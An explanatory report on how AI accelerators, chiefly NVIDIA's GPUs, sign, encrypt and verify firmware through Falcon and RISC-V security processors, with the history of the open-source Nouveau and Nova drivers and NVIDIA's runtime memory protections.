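# Encrypted firmware and RISC-V security processors in AI accelerators

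## What a security processor does, and how signing differs from encryption

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are installed in a server, called the host, that sends them work. An accelerator also contains several small processors that the user never programs, and the software they run is called firmware. In most data-centre accelerators, one of these, the security processor, checks firmware before the chip runs it and protects the keys used for that check. Newer security processors often use RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build processors for, though the processor design and its firmware can still be closed.

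For a long time, only engineers took much interest in security processors. Governments now ask whether someone could track, lock or switch off a chip after it is sold, and the answer depends largely on who can make the chip accept new firmware.

### Why an accelerator has firmware, and why something must check it

A GPU's memory, clocks and power supply must be set up before it can calculate anything, and managed for as long as it runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page lists initialisation, power management and secure firmware tasks as the work of the microcontrollers inside NVIDIA's GPUs. Fixed circuits could do some of this, but a manufacturer can correct firmware after the sale. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, notes that a whole computer may hold tens or hundreds of such microcontrollers.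 It lists graphics processors among the devices whose firmware has far-reaching privileges.

If a manufacturer can correct its firmware, someone else may be able to replace it. Firmware usually sits in a memory chip on the board or in a file on the host's disk. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the driver (the program through which the operating system controls the GPU) loads part of the firmware at each start, so whoever controls the host has access to that part just before the chip runs it. *FAARM* (2025) reports that on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are mostly used in phones, the host loads the microcontroller's firmware without any integrity check, so an attacker who has taken over the host's privileged software can load their own firmware.

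The check has to happen at power-on, before other firmware runs, because firmware already running could falsify a later check. Engineers call this secure boot. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, defines it in its *Hardware Secure Boot* specification as verifying the integrity of all code before the device may execute it.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 384 bits in the case of SHA-384. Changing a single byte of the input gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same value. A hash alone does not protect firmware, because an attacker who replaces the image (the firmware file) can also replace the hash stored beside it.

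A signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. If *m* is the image and *H* the hash function, the manufacturer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)) and ships *s* with the image. The chip hashes the image it has received, *m′*, and computes Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*). Verification succeeds only if *m′* equals *m* and *s* came from the matching private key. The chip therefore needs no secret to check the image. The Open Compute Project forbids designs in which the check depends on a secret inside the device, so someone who dismantles a compliant chip won't find a key that can sign images.

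One signature can cover a large firmware bundle. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, the manufacturer signs only a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each firmware image, so changing any byte in the bundle causes a signature or hash check to fail.

Symmetric encryption uses a single secret key *k*. The manufacturer encrypts the firmware image *m* by computing *c* = Encrypt(*k*, *m*), and anyone with *k* can recover *m* from *c*. Every chip that must read the image therefore needs the secret key, whereas checking a signature requires only a public key.

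### Why a public key in the same file proves nothing

A firmware image normally carries its own public key, which provides no security by itself. An attacker could write new firmware, generate a key pair, sign the firmware with the private key and enclose the public one. The signature would verify, but it would show only that whoever supplied the key also signed the firmware. According to *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the documentation for the open-source security chip OpenTitan, an attacker can trivially sign an image with an arbitrary key, so OpenTitan's boot code uses only authorised keys from the chip's one-time-programmable memory.

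Firmware verification relies on two fixed parts of the hardware, the boot ROM and the fuses. The boot ROM is the first code to run, and it is built into the silicon at manufacture and can't be updated. A fuse is a bit that can be set once and never reset. In the Open Compute Project's basic sequence, the fuses hold a hash of the signer's public key. At power-on, the boot ROM copies the firmware image and the public key supplied with it into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can swap them between verification and execution. It then hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the two match, it uses the key to verify the signature. If they differ, it tries the next firmware source.

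Storing a hash also saves fuses. In Caliptra, a 384-bit hash in fuses covers a list of manufacturer keys, while a single key of the largest type, designed to withstand quantum computers, takes 2,592 bytes. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the driver sends a hash, a public key and a signature to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the chip's internal root of trust. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page doesn't mention a fixed value that the FSP compares the key with, but without one, an attacker could pass the check by signing their own firmware and sending the matching public key.

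### Roots and chains of trust

The boot ROM and the fuses usually form the root of trust, the component that is assumed to be correct and that every later check depends on. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry says that because such components are "inherently trusted", they must be secure by design. The boot ROM verifies a first piece of replaceable firmware, which verifies the next, and so on until the chip is running. This sequence is called the chain of trust, and each stage can be trusted only if all the earlier ones can.

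The root of trust can itself have flaws. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for bugs in the code of three open-source root-of-trust projects, including Caliptra and OpenTitan. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs, a count that includes missing precautions against physical attack. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which an update can repair, but updates cannot fix a flaw in a boot ROM, so it remains in every chip of that design.

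Secure boot makes a yes-or-no decision inside the chip, while measured boot produces a record for someone outside it. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next before running it, and the root of trust signs the collected hashes with a key derived from a secret unique to the device. The signed report is called an attestation, and NVIDIA's H100 can send one to a remote party. The Open Compute Project leaves the recipient to decide which firmware is good, normally after the code has already run.

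### What encryption adds, and in which order

Signing protects firmware from unauthorised changes, and encryption keeps others from reading and copying it. Anyone can read a signed image unless it is also encrypted. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025), a draft internet standard for updating small connected devices, gives two reasons for encrypting firmware: attackers often need detailed knowledge of the code to exploit it, and competitors could reconstruct and reproduce it. The Open Compute Project treats encryption as an optional layer that does not replace the signature. Arm's *RSE image encryption* page describes a build system that signs and encrypts every image.

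For an encrypted image the general sequence is to fetch it, decrypt it with a key the chip holds, verify it and run it. The middle steps can change places:

- The Open Compute Project decrypts first. The boot ROM decrypts the image as it copies it into internal memory, then checks the signature. Trusted Firmware's *encrypted images* page gives the same order for MCUboot, a widely used open-source boot program.
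- STMicroelectronics verifies first. Its boot ROM decrypts only an image that it has already authenticated, then compares a hash of the decrypted text with one in the image's header.
- CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* also starts with the encrypted form: the firmware checks a SHA-384 hash of it, decrypts it and only then activates the result.

If the chip decrypts the firmware before verifying it, the signature covers exactly the code that will run, and one signature works for every copy the manufacturer sends out, even if each is encrypted differently. Checking the signature first keeps unverified data away from the decryption step. Tschofenig and colleagues allow a hash of the encrypted form, the plain form or both. In either order, the chip must not run the code until the checks are complete.

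### Four attempts on one image

Suppose an accelerator's manufacturer has just released firmware version 7 to fix a known flaw in version 6. The manufacturer has signed and encrypted both versions. The chip holds the decryption key, and its fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's public key and a minimum version number, which is now 7.

If someone changes one byte of the encrypted file, it no longer decrypts to the signed text, so the hashes differ and the chip rejects the image. Encryption alone might not detect the change. In counter mode, the form of encryption on Arm's page, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips only the same bit in the decrypted file.

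A thief who steals the encryption key can read firmware version 7, change it and encrypt the result correctly. The altered image decrypts, but it fails the signature check. Tschofenig and colleagues reach the same result for an attacker who breaks into a distributor with only encryption rights. However, every image encrypted under the stolen key is no longer secret, and nothing on the chip can restore that secrecy. Tschofenig and colleagues also strongly discourage sharing one key across a product family, because an attacker who obtains it can encrypt images and send them to every device that uses it.

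If the attacker supplies an old signed release, such as version 6, exactly as the manufacturer released it, it decrypts and its signature is valid, so only rollback protection can stop it. The chip compares the version number with a minimum stored in its fuses, which can only rise, and rejects the firmware if its version is lower. However, in the Open Compute Project's example, the boot ROM raises the minimum when it first authenticates a newer release, so a chip that has never started version 7 would still accept version 6. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the version check off.

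A thief who has stolen the signing key can write new firmware, label it version 8 and sign it. The public key matches the fuses, the signature verifies and the version number is high enough, so the chip can't distinguish this firmware from the manufacturer's own. If the chip accepts only encrypted images, a thief without the encryption key may still be blocked, but this protection is unreliable because the same thief may well have both keys.

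Protection against a stolen signing key comes from outside the firmware image. The manufacturer can revoke the key by having chips burn more fuses, but under the Open Compute Project's rules the instruction to do so arrives in a signed image. Someone who has the chip and prefers the forged firmware can avoid the revocation by never installing that image. A chip can also require a second signature from the customer, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge firmware. The manufacturer can keep the root key offline and use it only to sign a list of working keys, which exposes the root key less often.

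All four outcomes assume that the check runs as designed. Someone with physical access to the chip may be able to disturb the hardware so that an unsigned image passes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips might enforce rules on their own use, describes this risk for devices without protection against it.

### Who is outside, and what they might want to do

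"Attacker" is too broad a word for the disputes over AI chips. The manufacturer lawfully holds the key that the thief in the last attempt had to steal, and a government with power over the manufacturer may be able to gain use of it.

| Party | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Holder: whoever physically has the chip, lawfully or not | The chip, the board, the host and unlimited time | The manufacturer's private key |
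| Host administrator | The operating system, the driver, the firmware files and commands to the chip | The private key, and often physical access |
| Remote attacker | Whatever the network or a software flaw exposes, at worst as much as the administrator | The private key and physical access |
| Manufacturer | The private key, the design, and the ROM and fuses before sale | A sure way to reach the chip after sale |
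| Government acting through the manufacturer | Legal power over what the manufacturer signs | Any route to the chip that the manufacturer lacks |

These roles can overlap. A cloud company, for example, is both holder and administrator. MacDonald and colleagues assume an adversary who controls everything that crosses the security processor's external interfaces, including firmware images, but not the code inside it. This adversary is roughly a hostile administrator.

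The manufacturer's control over firmware depends on whose keys the chip accepts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that changing accelerator firmware would require substantial help from chip designers, because the designs are proprietary and secure boot accepts only signed changes. The Open Compute Project wants buyers to be able to replace the manufacturer's keys entirely, and wants manufacturers to keep no master unlock or backdoor keys. On a chip built that way, a government could not change the firmware through the manufacturer once the buyer had installed its own keys.

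*Reading* firmware means obtaining its code in unencrypted form. Encryption guards against this. Someone who succeeds can learn from the code but gains no power to change anything. *Altering* firmware means getting the chip to run code the manufacturer hasn't approved, or an old version it has withdrawn. Signatures and rollback protection guard against this.

Disabling a chip takes much less, because an attacker can damage the stored firmware without a key, and secure boot will not start damaged firmware. Regenscheid's 2017 draft warned that an attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently, so the final *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) ask for recovery as well as protection and detection. The Open Compute Project also requires that a device be recoverable after a failed check. A manufacturer can disable a chip by signing firmware that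 stops working under some condition, which the chip's holder could then remove only by altering the firmware. Some settings can change without new firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP accepts commands that toggle functions such as memory error correction and confidential computing, though the examples in the kernel documentation include no command to turn off the chip.

*Observing* a chip means learning where it is, what firmware it runs or how heavily it is being used. An administrator can measure its load without changing the firmware, and an attestation lets a remote party learn which firmware is running without giving that party control over it. Encrypted firmware does not prevent observation, and can make it harder for the chip's holder to find out what the chip reports about itself.

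## NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs: firmware checked by Falcon processors

NVIDIA's Ampere generation dates from 2020 and includes the A100 data-centre accelerator. Several microcontrollers called Falcons share the work of checking an Ampere GPU's firmware, and firmware that has passed one check carries out the next. NVIDIA has since replaced the Falcons with RISC-V cores, and from the Hopper generation on, a shorter chain of checks starts from one processor.

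Much of the public detail comes from pages written for Nova, a new open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, draws only on public drivers and documents. It uses the GA102, an Ampere chip found mainly in graphics cards, as its example. The A100 contains a different chip, the GA100, and the documentation's *VBIOS* page says that other GPUs could vary, so some details below may not hold for the A100.

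### Inside a Falcon

NVIDIA first built the Falcon to control a video decoder and then reused it throughout the GPU, according to *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021). The two independent researchers had spent years working out how the Falcon operates in the Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console. The Tegra X1's Falcons are older than Ampere's.

Three Falcons matter for Ampere's start-up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU once it is running, SEC2 is a security engine, and the power management unit (PMU) handles power and clock speeds.

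A Falcon keeps its instructions in one internal memory and its data in another. A small copying engine moves blocks between these memories and external memory, either the host's or the GPU's. A protection unit controls which external memory the engine can access. To start a Falcon, the driver resets it, uses the engine to copy in the firmware, and starts the processor core. On some Falcons, the core can run RISC-V code as well as code written for NVIDIA's own instruction set.

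Each Falcon in the boot chain also has its own boot ROM, which the driver controls through registers (small storage cells for passing settings between software and hardware). The ROM has a narrower role than in the general scheme of secure boot. On the Tegra X1, hexkyz and SciresM found that a Falcon stays idle after power-on until the host gives it code. The ROM takes over only when that code calls for firmware at the highest security level.

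### Three security levels

A Falcon runs its firmware at one of three levels, which determine how much of the chip the firmware can touch.

| Level | What the firmware may touch | Who loads it on Ampere | What checks its signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy secure | Almost everything on the chip | The host's driver | The Falcon's boot ROM |
| Light secure | Some privileged functions | Heavy-secure firmware | Heavy-secure firmware |
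| Non-secure | Nothing privileged | Normally heavy-secure firmware | Heavy-secure firmware, if the image has a signature |

The host can load heavy-secure firmware because the boot ROM checks it before it runs. The boot ROM doesn't check light-secure firmware. Heavy-secure firmware checks it in software, so the heavy-secure firmware must already be running, usually on another Falcon. The host can't load light-secure firmware directly because nothing would check it before it received its privileges. hexkyz and SciresM report that a Falcon on the Tegra X1 enters light-secure mode through a register that only heavy-secure firmware can write, so the hardware enforces this order.

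On the Tegra X1, the host can load and fully control code at the lowest security level, non-secure. On Ampere, the host typically loads neither non-secure nor light-secure firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

### From reset to a running GPU

The first firmware comes from the video BIOS, a set of images in a memory chip that belongs to the GPU. One of these images, FWSEC ("firmware security"), runs on the GSP at the heavy-secure level, so the GSP's boot ROM verifies it. In the GA102's video BIOS, FWSEC comes with one or more 384-byte signatures made with RSA, a public-key method.

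FWSEC then verifies and loads the firmware for other Falcons. This includes the device-initialisation program, devinit, which FWSEC starts on the PMU at the light-secure level. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* page describes devinit as an interpreter that runs a script of register reads and writes. The script sets the GPU's memory timing, switches on power in the right order, configures the clocks and sets up thermal management. Most of the GPU is unusable until the script finishes. The script also runs whenever the GPU resumes from suspension.

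All this happens before the host loads its driver. When initialisation is complete, FWSEC clears the GPU's memory and sets a signal that the driver waits for. The driver can't read that signal until FWSEC lowers the privilege level on the register that holds it.

The driver first runs FWSEC again with a different command. It reads the FWSEC image from the video BIOS and sets the registers so that the GSP copies the image into internal memory, where the boot ROM verifies it. FWSEC then sets aside a write-protected region of the GPU's memory, called WPR2, and fills it with data needed for power management. Neither the host CPU nor light-secure firmware can create this region, and once it exists, only heavy-secure firmware can access it.

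The driver next loads a program called Booter onto SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter and runs it at the heavy-secure level. Booter then authenticates GSP-RM, the GSP's main firmware, and starts it on the GSP at the light-secure level.

*[PATCH v5 09/12] gpu* (Courbot, 2025), a proposed addition to Nova by the NVIDIA engineer Alexandre Courbot, describes another link in that chain, a small RISC-V program that Booter loads onto the GSP and that validates and starts the main firmware. According to the kernel documentation, Booter authenticates GSP-RM, but according to Courbot's code comments, the small program does. Booter may check the small program, which then checks GSP-RM, but neither source states this.

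The last image to load is SEC2-RTOS, the light-secure firmware that SEC2 needs for normal operation. The host isn't allowed to load it, and GSP-RM can't either, because GSP-RM also runs only at the light-secure level. The GSP therefore temporarily stops running GSP-RM, and the host loads a heavy-secure program onto the GSP. The boot ROM verifies this program, which then loads SEC2-RTOS onto SEC2. Afterward, the GSP resumes running GSP-RM.

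A host administrator can control much of this sequence through the driver, which supplies Booter and GSP-RM and decides when each stage starts. The administrator can prevent the GPU from finishing startup by withholding a file, but cannot run different firmware without NVIDIA's signature or a flaw in one of the checks.

Several Ampere data-centre cards carry a second root of trust, a separate chip called the CEC1712. During a shortage of these chips, NVIDIA began selling versions of the 80 GB A100 PCIe card and five other models without the chip. NVIDIA explained in a customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, that these versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation, key revocation and the ability to update firmware without going through the host.

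NVIDIA expected the root of trust inside the GPU to be enough for most customers. But without key revocation, these cards would keep accepting firmware signed with a stolen key, at least based on the features in the notice.

### Which firmware is encrypted

Public sources are much clearer about signatures than about encryption. NVIDIA's account of how its GPU security developed lists "encrypted firmware" among the features added through the Turing and Ampere generations. The same list includes firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the hardware to make a check go wrong. The account doesn't name the encrypted images or explain where the key comes from.

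The kernel documentation describes how Ampere checks signatures but doesn't mention encryption. So there is public evidence that FWSEC, Booter and GSP-RM are signed, but these accounts don't show whether any of them is also encrypted.

The best public description of how a Falcon handles encrypted firmware covers the Tegra X1, and much of it comes from reverse engineering by hexkyz and SciresM. Before secure firmware starts, the code that loads it can set a bit marking it as encrypted. The boot ROM then decrypts the firmware in place in the Falcon's instruction memory, using a secret held in hardware. Some Falcons have access to 64 such secrets, stored in fuses. Separate access rules control whether firmware can read a secret, overwrite it or use it as a key, so a program can decrypt data with a secret it can't read.

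The hardware blocks the host from accessing the Falcon's instruction and data memories while the boot ROM or heavy-secure firmware is running. On the Tegra X1, the firmware is therefore encrypted in ordinary storage and exists as plaintext only inside the Falcon.

A Falcon's firmware package can contain both encrypted and readable parts. Switchbrew, a wiki where researchers document the Switch, divides one such package into six parts. Two are code that is neither encrypted nor authenticated, one is authenticated but readable, one is both encrypted and authenticated, one mixes protected and unprotected code, and one holds key data.

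If NVIDIA ships the same encrypted file to every owner of a given chip, those chips share a decryption key, and anyone who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the firmware for all of them. No public source establishes whether NVIDIA does this for Ampere.

The Tegra X1's authentication has a related weakness. Its security Falcon supports only one cryptographic method, a symmetric cipher called AES with 128-bit keys, and checks a 16-byte "signature". Without a public-key method, the check has to rely on a secret inside the chip, and anyone who obtained that secret could make valid signatures, so this is not signing in the strict sense. NVIDIA calls the check it introduced with the Volta generation "AES authentication". *CVE-2021-23201*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that may let a user with elevated privileges generate valid firmware for an internal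 NVIDIA microcontroller.

Ampere seems to have closed off this route. The GA102's FWSEC image has RSA signatures, whose private key never needs to enter a chip. In its *Security Notice* (2021), a response to published research on the Tegra chips, NVIDIA wrote that Ampere products were not affected, although direct access to a GPU could expose the four generations from Maxwell to Turing. The Tegra findings may also not apply to Ampere's encryption, because they show how an earlier Falcon worked and NVIDIA may have changed how keys are handled as well.

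### What signing did to an independent driver

NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware on its GPUs well before Ampere. The first people this hindered were the volunteers and Red Hat engineers who developed Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver. They had worked out how NVIDIA's hardware behaved, largely without the company's help, and written their own software for it.

In September 2014, NVIDIA's Andy Ritger wrote in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of the new Maxwell generation would be available only to Falcon firmware signed by NVIDIA (Ritger, 2014). He called the restricted set "pretty small" but expected it to grow, and he suspected that the decision would not be popular.

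The requirement took full effect with the second group of Maxwell chips, the GM200 and its relatives. In the message accompanying Nouveau's first code for the new process, Courbot explained that essential Falcons, especially those controlling the graphics engine, could reach privileged registers only with signed firmware. The driver had to package the firmware with its signatures and pass them to a heavy-secure Falcon. A signed loader on that Falcon copied the package into a write-protected region, checked the signatures and started the verified firmware. The write protection prevented the host from changing the firmware after the check. Ampere's Booter and WPR2 follow much the same pattern.

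Nouveau's developers could write their own loader, but they couldn't sign it, so they had to wait for NVIDIA. According to the timeline in *Status Report*, the first of these GPUs went on sale in September 2014, NVIDIA released firmware for them in February 2016, and Nouveau gained graphics acceleration the following month, about a year and a half after the first GPUs went on sale.

Even then, as Courbot explained in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau* (Courbot, 2016), the loader NVIDIA had built specially for Nouveau could load firmware only for the graphics engine, not for the PMU. NVIDIA eventually wanted to give Nouveau the same firmware as its own driver, but its engineers changed the driver and the firmware together, whereas Linux has to keep old kernels working with whatever firmware is installed.

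Without signed PMU firmware, Nouveau couldn't properly manage clock speeds. A GPU starts at a low speed, and the driver normally raises it when there is work to do. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* reported that Nouveau would run cards from the next generation, Pascal, at their start-up speeds, which are usually very low.

Developers found partial ways around this. By November 2017, Karol Herbst had working patches for manually changing the clock speed of GeForce GTX 900 cards. *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* (Larabel, 2017) reported that the patches were intended mainly for laptops and fanless cards because the PMU firmware was missing. That firmware also controlled the fan, and running a card faster without being able to cool it is risky.

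Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs* page still gives "little hope" of speed control for the second group of Maxwell chips, most Pascal chips and the GV100, which is the chip in the V100, the data-centre accelerator that came before the A100. These chips could run faster, but they require signed firmware, and Nouveau's developers had none that the hardware would accept. Nouveau does support manual speed control on several older generations, whose firmware needed no signature.

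### After NVIDIA opened its kernel modules

In May 2022, NVIDIA announced open-source kernel modules, the part of its driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel. According to Red Hat's slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, this became possible because NVIDIA had moved its "secrets" and most proprietary functions into firmware on the GSP, so the remaining kernel code was no longer secret. The approach worked only on Turing and later GPUs, whose GSP can run RISC-V code.

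The move also helped Nouveau. GSP-RM manages clock speeds itself, so an open driver that can load it and send it commands no longer needs separate PMU firmware from NVIDIA. Ben Skeggs of Red Hat posted 44 patches to do this, as Phoronix reported in *Nouveau Patches Posted For Running On NVIDIA GSP-RM Firmware*. Some of the definitions Nouveau needs to communicate with the firmware came from NVIDIA's newly open code. The work entered Linux 6.7 in November 2023, and Nouveau now adjusts clock speeds automatically on Turing and newer GPUs. It did not help owners of the chips in between, from the GM200 to the GV100.

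NVIDIA now contributes directly to Nova as well. Courbot (2025) added the code that lets Nova operate Ampere's Falcons and prepare the GSP to start, the kind of procedure Nouveau's developers once had to discover for themselves. Lyude Paul of Red Hat reviewed the code, and Skeggs found a bug that could have stopped the GSP from booting.

An outsider can now read the driver, change it and still use the GPU at full speed. Anyone can also load NVIDIA's signed copy of GSP-RM, but an altered copy would fail the signature check. Because that firmware now does more of the driver's former work, owners of newer GPUs depend on more closed code in the chip, even though more of the code on the host is open. Drivers also still depend on NVIDIA's release schedule. For example, in Courbot's patch of September 2025, Nova requests one specific firmware version, 535.113.01.

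## NVIDIA's move from Falcon to RISC-V cores

The GSP can do much of the driver's former work because its processor is far more capable than the original Falcon. In July 2016, NVIDIA (2016) told a workshop of RISC-V developers why it wanted to replace Falcon. By then, more than 15 kinds of hardware engine contained one. The design took up little silicon, but it was over ten years old, and new uses needed more speed and memory than it could offer.

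### Why NVIDIA built its own core

Falcon's addresses were at most 32 bits wide, enough for about 4 GB of memory, while the largest A100 has 80 GB. Falcon also had no data cache (a fast store for recently used data) and could not run a full operating system. Its security levels restricted what firmware could access, but Electronic Design's *The Rise of RISC-V on Display at Workshop* (2017) noted that Falcon had no protection between threads, the separate tasks running on one core.

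NVIDIA compared six options: three Arm cores, one from Synopsys, an open-source RISC-V core called Rocket, and an improved Falcon. It wanted a core smaller than 0.1 square millimetres with more than twice Falcon's speed, 64-bit addresses, and the freedom to add instructions. An improved Falcon would have missed the speed and address targets. The only Arm core with 64-bit addresses was too large, and NVIDIA could not have extended its instruction set. Rocket met all four requirements but lacked the fast local memory that NVIDIA also wanted, so the company adopted the RISC-V instruction set and designed its own core, NVRISCV.

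NVIDIA reported that the new RISC-V core did 1.8 to 3 times as much work per clock cycle as Falcon, depending on the benchmark, and took up about twice the area. NVIDIA first planned to add it to the existing Falcon as a second core behind the same interface, which is why some Falcons can run both kinds of code. Engineers therefore did not have to redesign the hardware around the Falcon, and security software stayed separate from everything else.

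### Peregrine and its many jobs

NVRISCV sits inside a subsystem called Peregrine, which adds security circuits and an engine for copying data. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a summary of a keynote by NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans, engineers choose a 32-bit or 64-bit core and the extensions needed for each use. One extension, a 2 kB unit of memory management unique to NVIDIA, makes older software run 50% faster.

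More than 30 applications share one set of boot code, operating system, separation kernel and libraries. This saves work, but a flaw in the shared code could affect many controllers at once.

A typical NVIDIA chip contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, so a billion cores would be enough for 25 to 100 million chips. One billion is the usual figure for 2024, though it is unclear whether it covers one year's shipments or all shipments up to then. TechSpot's *Nvidia projected to ship roughly a billion RISC-V cores in its products* called the number an "unofficial" estimate. Gangal (2024), in *NVIDIA’s RISC-V Transformation*, reported "billions" for 2024 alone, but NVIDIA's later statements support the lower figure.

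Most of these cores do jobs other than security, such as running video codecs, displays and cameras, preparing memory for use, managing power and routing network packets. In some of NVIDIA's chips for cars and other devices, a separate deep learning accelerator uses a RISC-V vector unit for part of the AI arithmetic. On the GPU itself, the RISC-V cores control the chip, and other circuits do the arithmetic.

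The GSP is the most powerful of these controllers. The host's driver used to write to the GPU's control registers itself. It now sends high-level commands to the GSP, which turns them into register writes. To do this, the GSP has full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory and display controllers. Anyone who gained control of its firmware could in principle interfere with any work on the GPU or stop the GPU entirely.

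### Protections for firmware that is already running

Secure boot checks where firmware came from but does not check it for bugs. An attacker who finds a bug in signed firmware may be able to take control of it while it runs, for example by sending it a malformed command, without changing the stored image. Most of the protections in NVIDIA's cores are meant to prevent such attacks or limit the damage.

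Adam Zabrocki, NVIDIA's director of offensive security, and Marko Mitic, a system software manager, presented the company's approach at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2025. In their abstract, they claim that existing models could not solve the problems of a proprietary architecture on this scale, so NVIDIA created its own security architecture from scratch. Outsiders have few ways to check the company's claims about its own products.

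The most basic protection is dividing software into privilege modes. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, lists three for RISC-V: user mode, supervisor mode for an operating system, and machine mode for the most trusted code. The simplest controllers have only machine mode, so all their code is fully trusted.

Physical memory protection (PMP) lets machine-mode code set which memory ranges less privileged code may read, write or execute. According to webinar slides on e4ds, an electronics site, the hardware interrupts any program that breaks a rule, and trusted code can lock a range's settings against later changes. For instance, an attacker who takes over the code that handles commands from the host still can't read keys in a range closed to that code.

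PMP helps less when the bug is in machine-mode code. *Dorami*, a research project on RISC-V security software, addresses a common case in which the program that isolates others shares machine mode with a large amount of vendor firmware. A bug in that firmware can then undermine the isolation. RISC-V International's *Ratified Extensions* lists a November 2021 enhancement that lets a chip restrict machine mode's own memory access.

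PMP also checks only the core's own accesses. Peregrine's copying engine moves data by direct memory access (DMA), without passing it through the core, and other devices on a chip can do the same. Firmware that can't read a protected range might therefore use a DMA engine to copy the contents somewhere readable. IOPMP closes this gap by applying similar rules to devices, checking which device made a request and whether it may access that range.

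RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* still had no IOPMP specification in August 2026, although Zabrocki and Mitic describe IOPMP as an NVIDIA extension that was "later ratified" as part of the RISC-V standard. *RISC-V Vote Status* shows that 22 of 26 eligible voters backed giving the group working on IOPMP another year, in a vote that closed that July. NVIDIA's chips may well contain IOPMP, but outsiders have no ratified text to compare it with.

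Pointer masking helps firmware detect its own memory errors. A pointer is a number that refers to a place in memory. On a 64-bit core, it has more bits than any current chip needs, and masking makes the processor ignore the top ones so that software can store a small label, or tag, there. When firmware sets aside a block of memory, it gives the block and the pointer the same tag. If it later uses that pointer to reach past the end of the block, or uses it after releasing the block for another purpose, the tags usually differ and the program stops.

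The tags can still match by chance. With random tags of *n* bits, this happens once in 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, or once in 16 for a 4-bit tag, so tagging makes an attack unreliable but not impossible.

NVIDIA submitted pointer masking to RISC-V International, which ratified a standard version in October 2024. GCC Newspaper's *Enable address tagging on 64-bit RISC-V with pointer masking* (2026) reports that GCC, a widely used compiler, can now use it for checks of this kind. The compiler adds instructions to compare the tags, and these take time to run. With hardware memory tagging, the processor would compare the tags itself at every read and write. RISC-V International has a project to define an extension for this, but its list of ratified extensions, whose latest entry dates from August 2025, doesn't include one.

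Control-flow integrity guards against attacks that reuse the firmware's own code. When a function finishes, the processor returns to an address saved in memory. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the processor run pieces of the firmware in an order NVIDIA never intended. Every instruction still comes from the signed image, so the signature check can't detect the attack. The RISC-V standard for control-flow integrity, ratified in June 2024, has two defences. A shadow stack holds a protected second copy of each return address, and the processor stops if the copies differ. Landing pads mark the only places where a jump to a computed address may arrive.

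It is unclear whether NVIDIA already sells chips with control-flow integrity or memory tagging. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) and Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025) list both among the hardware features NVIDIA presented at Black Hat. But the speakers' abstract, which is better evidence because it comes from NVIDIA, lists both among the company's preparations for future threats. In the DEF CON version of the talk, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, Zabrocki (2025) also describes memory tagging as something he is still working on. Security Point Break also wrongly describes pointer masking as a way of scrambling addresses.

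These protections are not enough against fault injection by someone with physical access to the chip. Zabrocki and Matrosov (2021) reported in *Glitching RISC-V chips* that NVIDIA's product security team had found an ambiguous passage in the RISC-V specification that could leave processors open to such attacks. Conference Intel lists "hardware glitch protections" among NVIDIA's defences but doesn't explain them. Chip designers commonly make these attacks harder by adding sensors for abnormal voltage or having the chip repeat its most important checks.

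### The separation kernel

Memory protection works only if trustworthy software sets the rules. On NVIDIA's cores, a small program called the separation kernel sets most of these rules. It divides a core into partitions, each with its own software and memory. RISC-V International compares it to "a very basic hypervisor", a program that runs several virtual machines on one server.

In a typical design, the kernel runs at the highest privilege level. It loads the memory rules for one partition, lets that partition run, saves its state and then loads the rules for the next. Partitions can exchange data only through channels the kernel allows. Because the kernel does little else, it can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

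On the GSP, the kernel helps several cloud customers share a GPU. Each customer's virtual machine has a matching partition on the GSP, and the kernel keeps these partitions from interfering with one another. Partitioning also lets software certified to ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for cars, run beside uncertified software. Security Point Break reports that each partition has its own signed configuration and that the other partitions keep running if one fails or an attacker takes it over.

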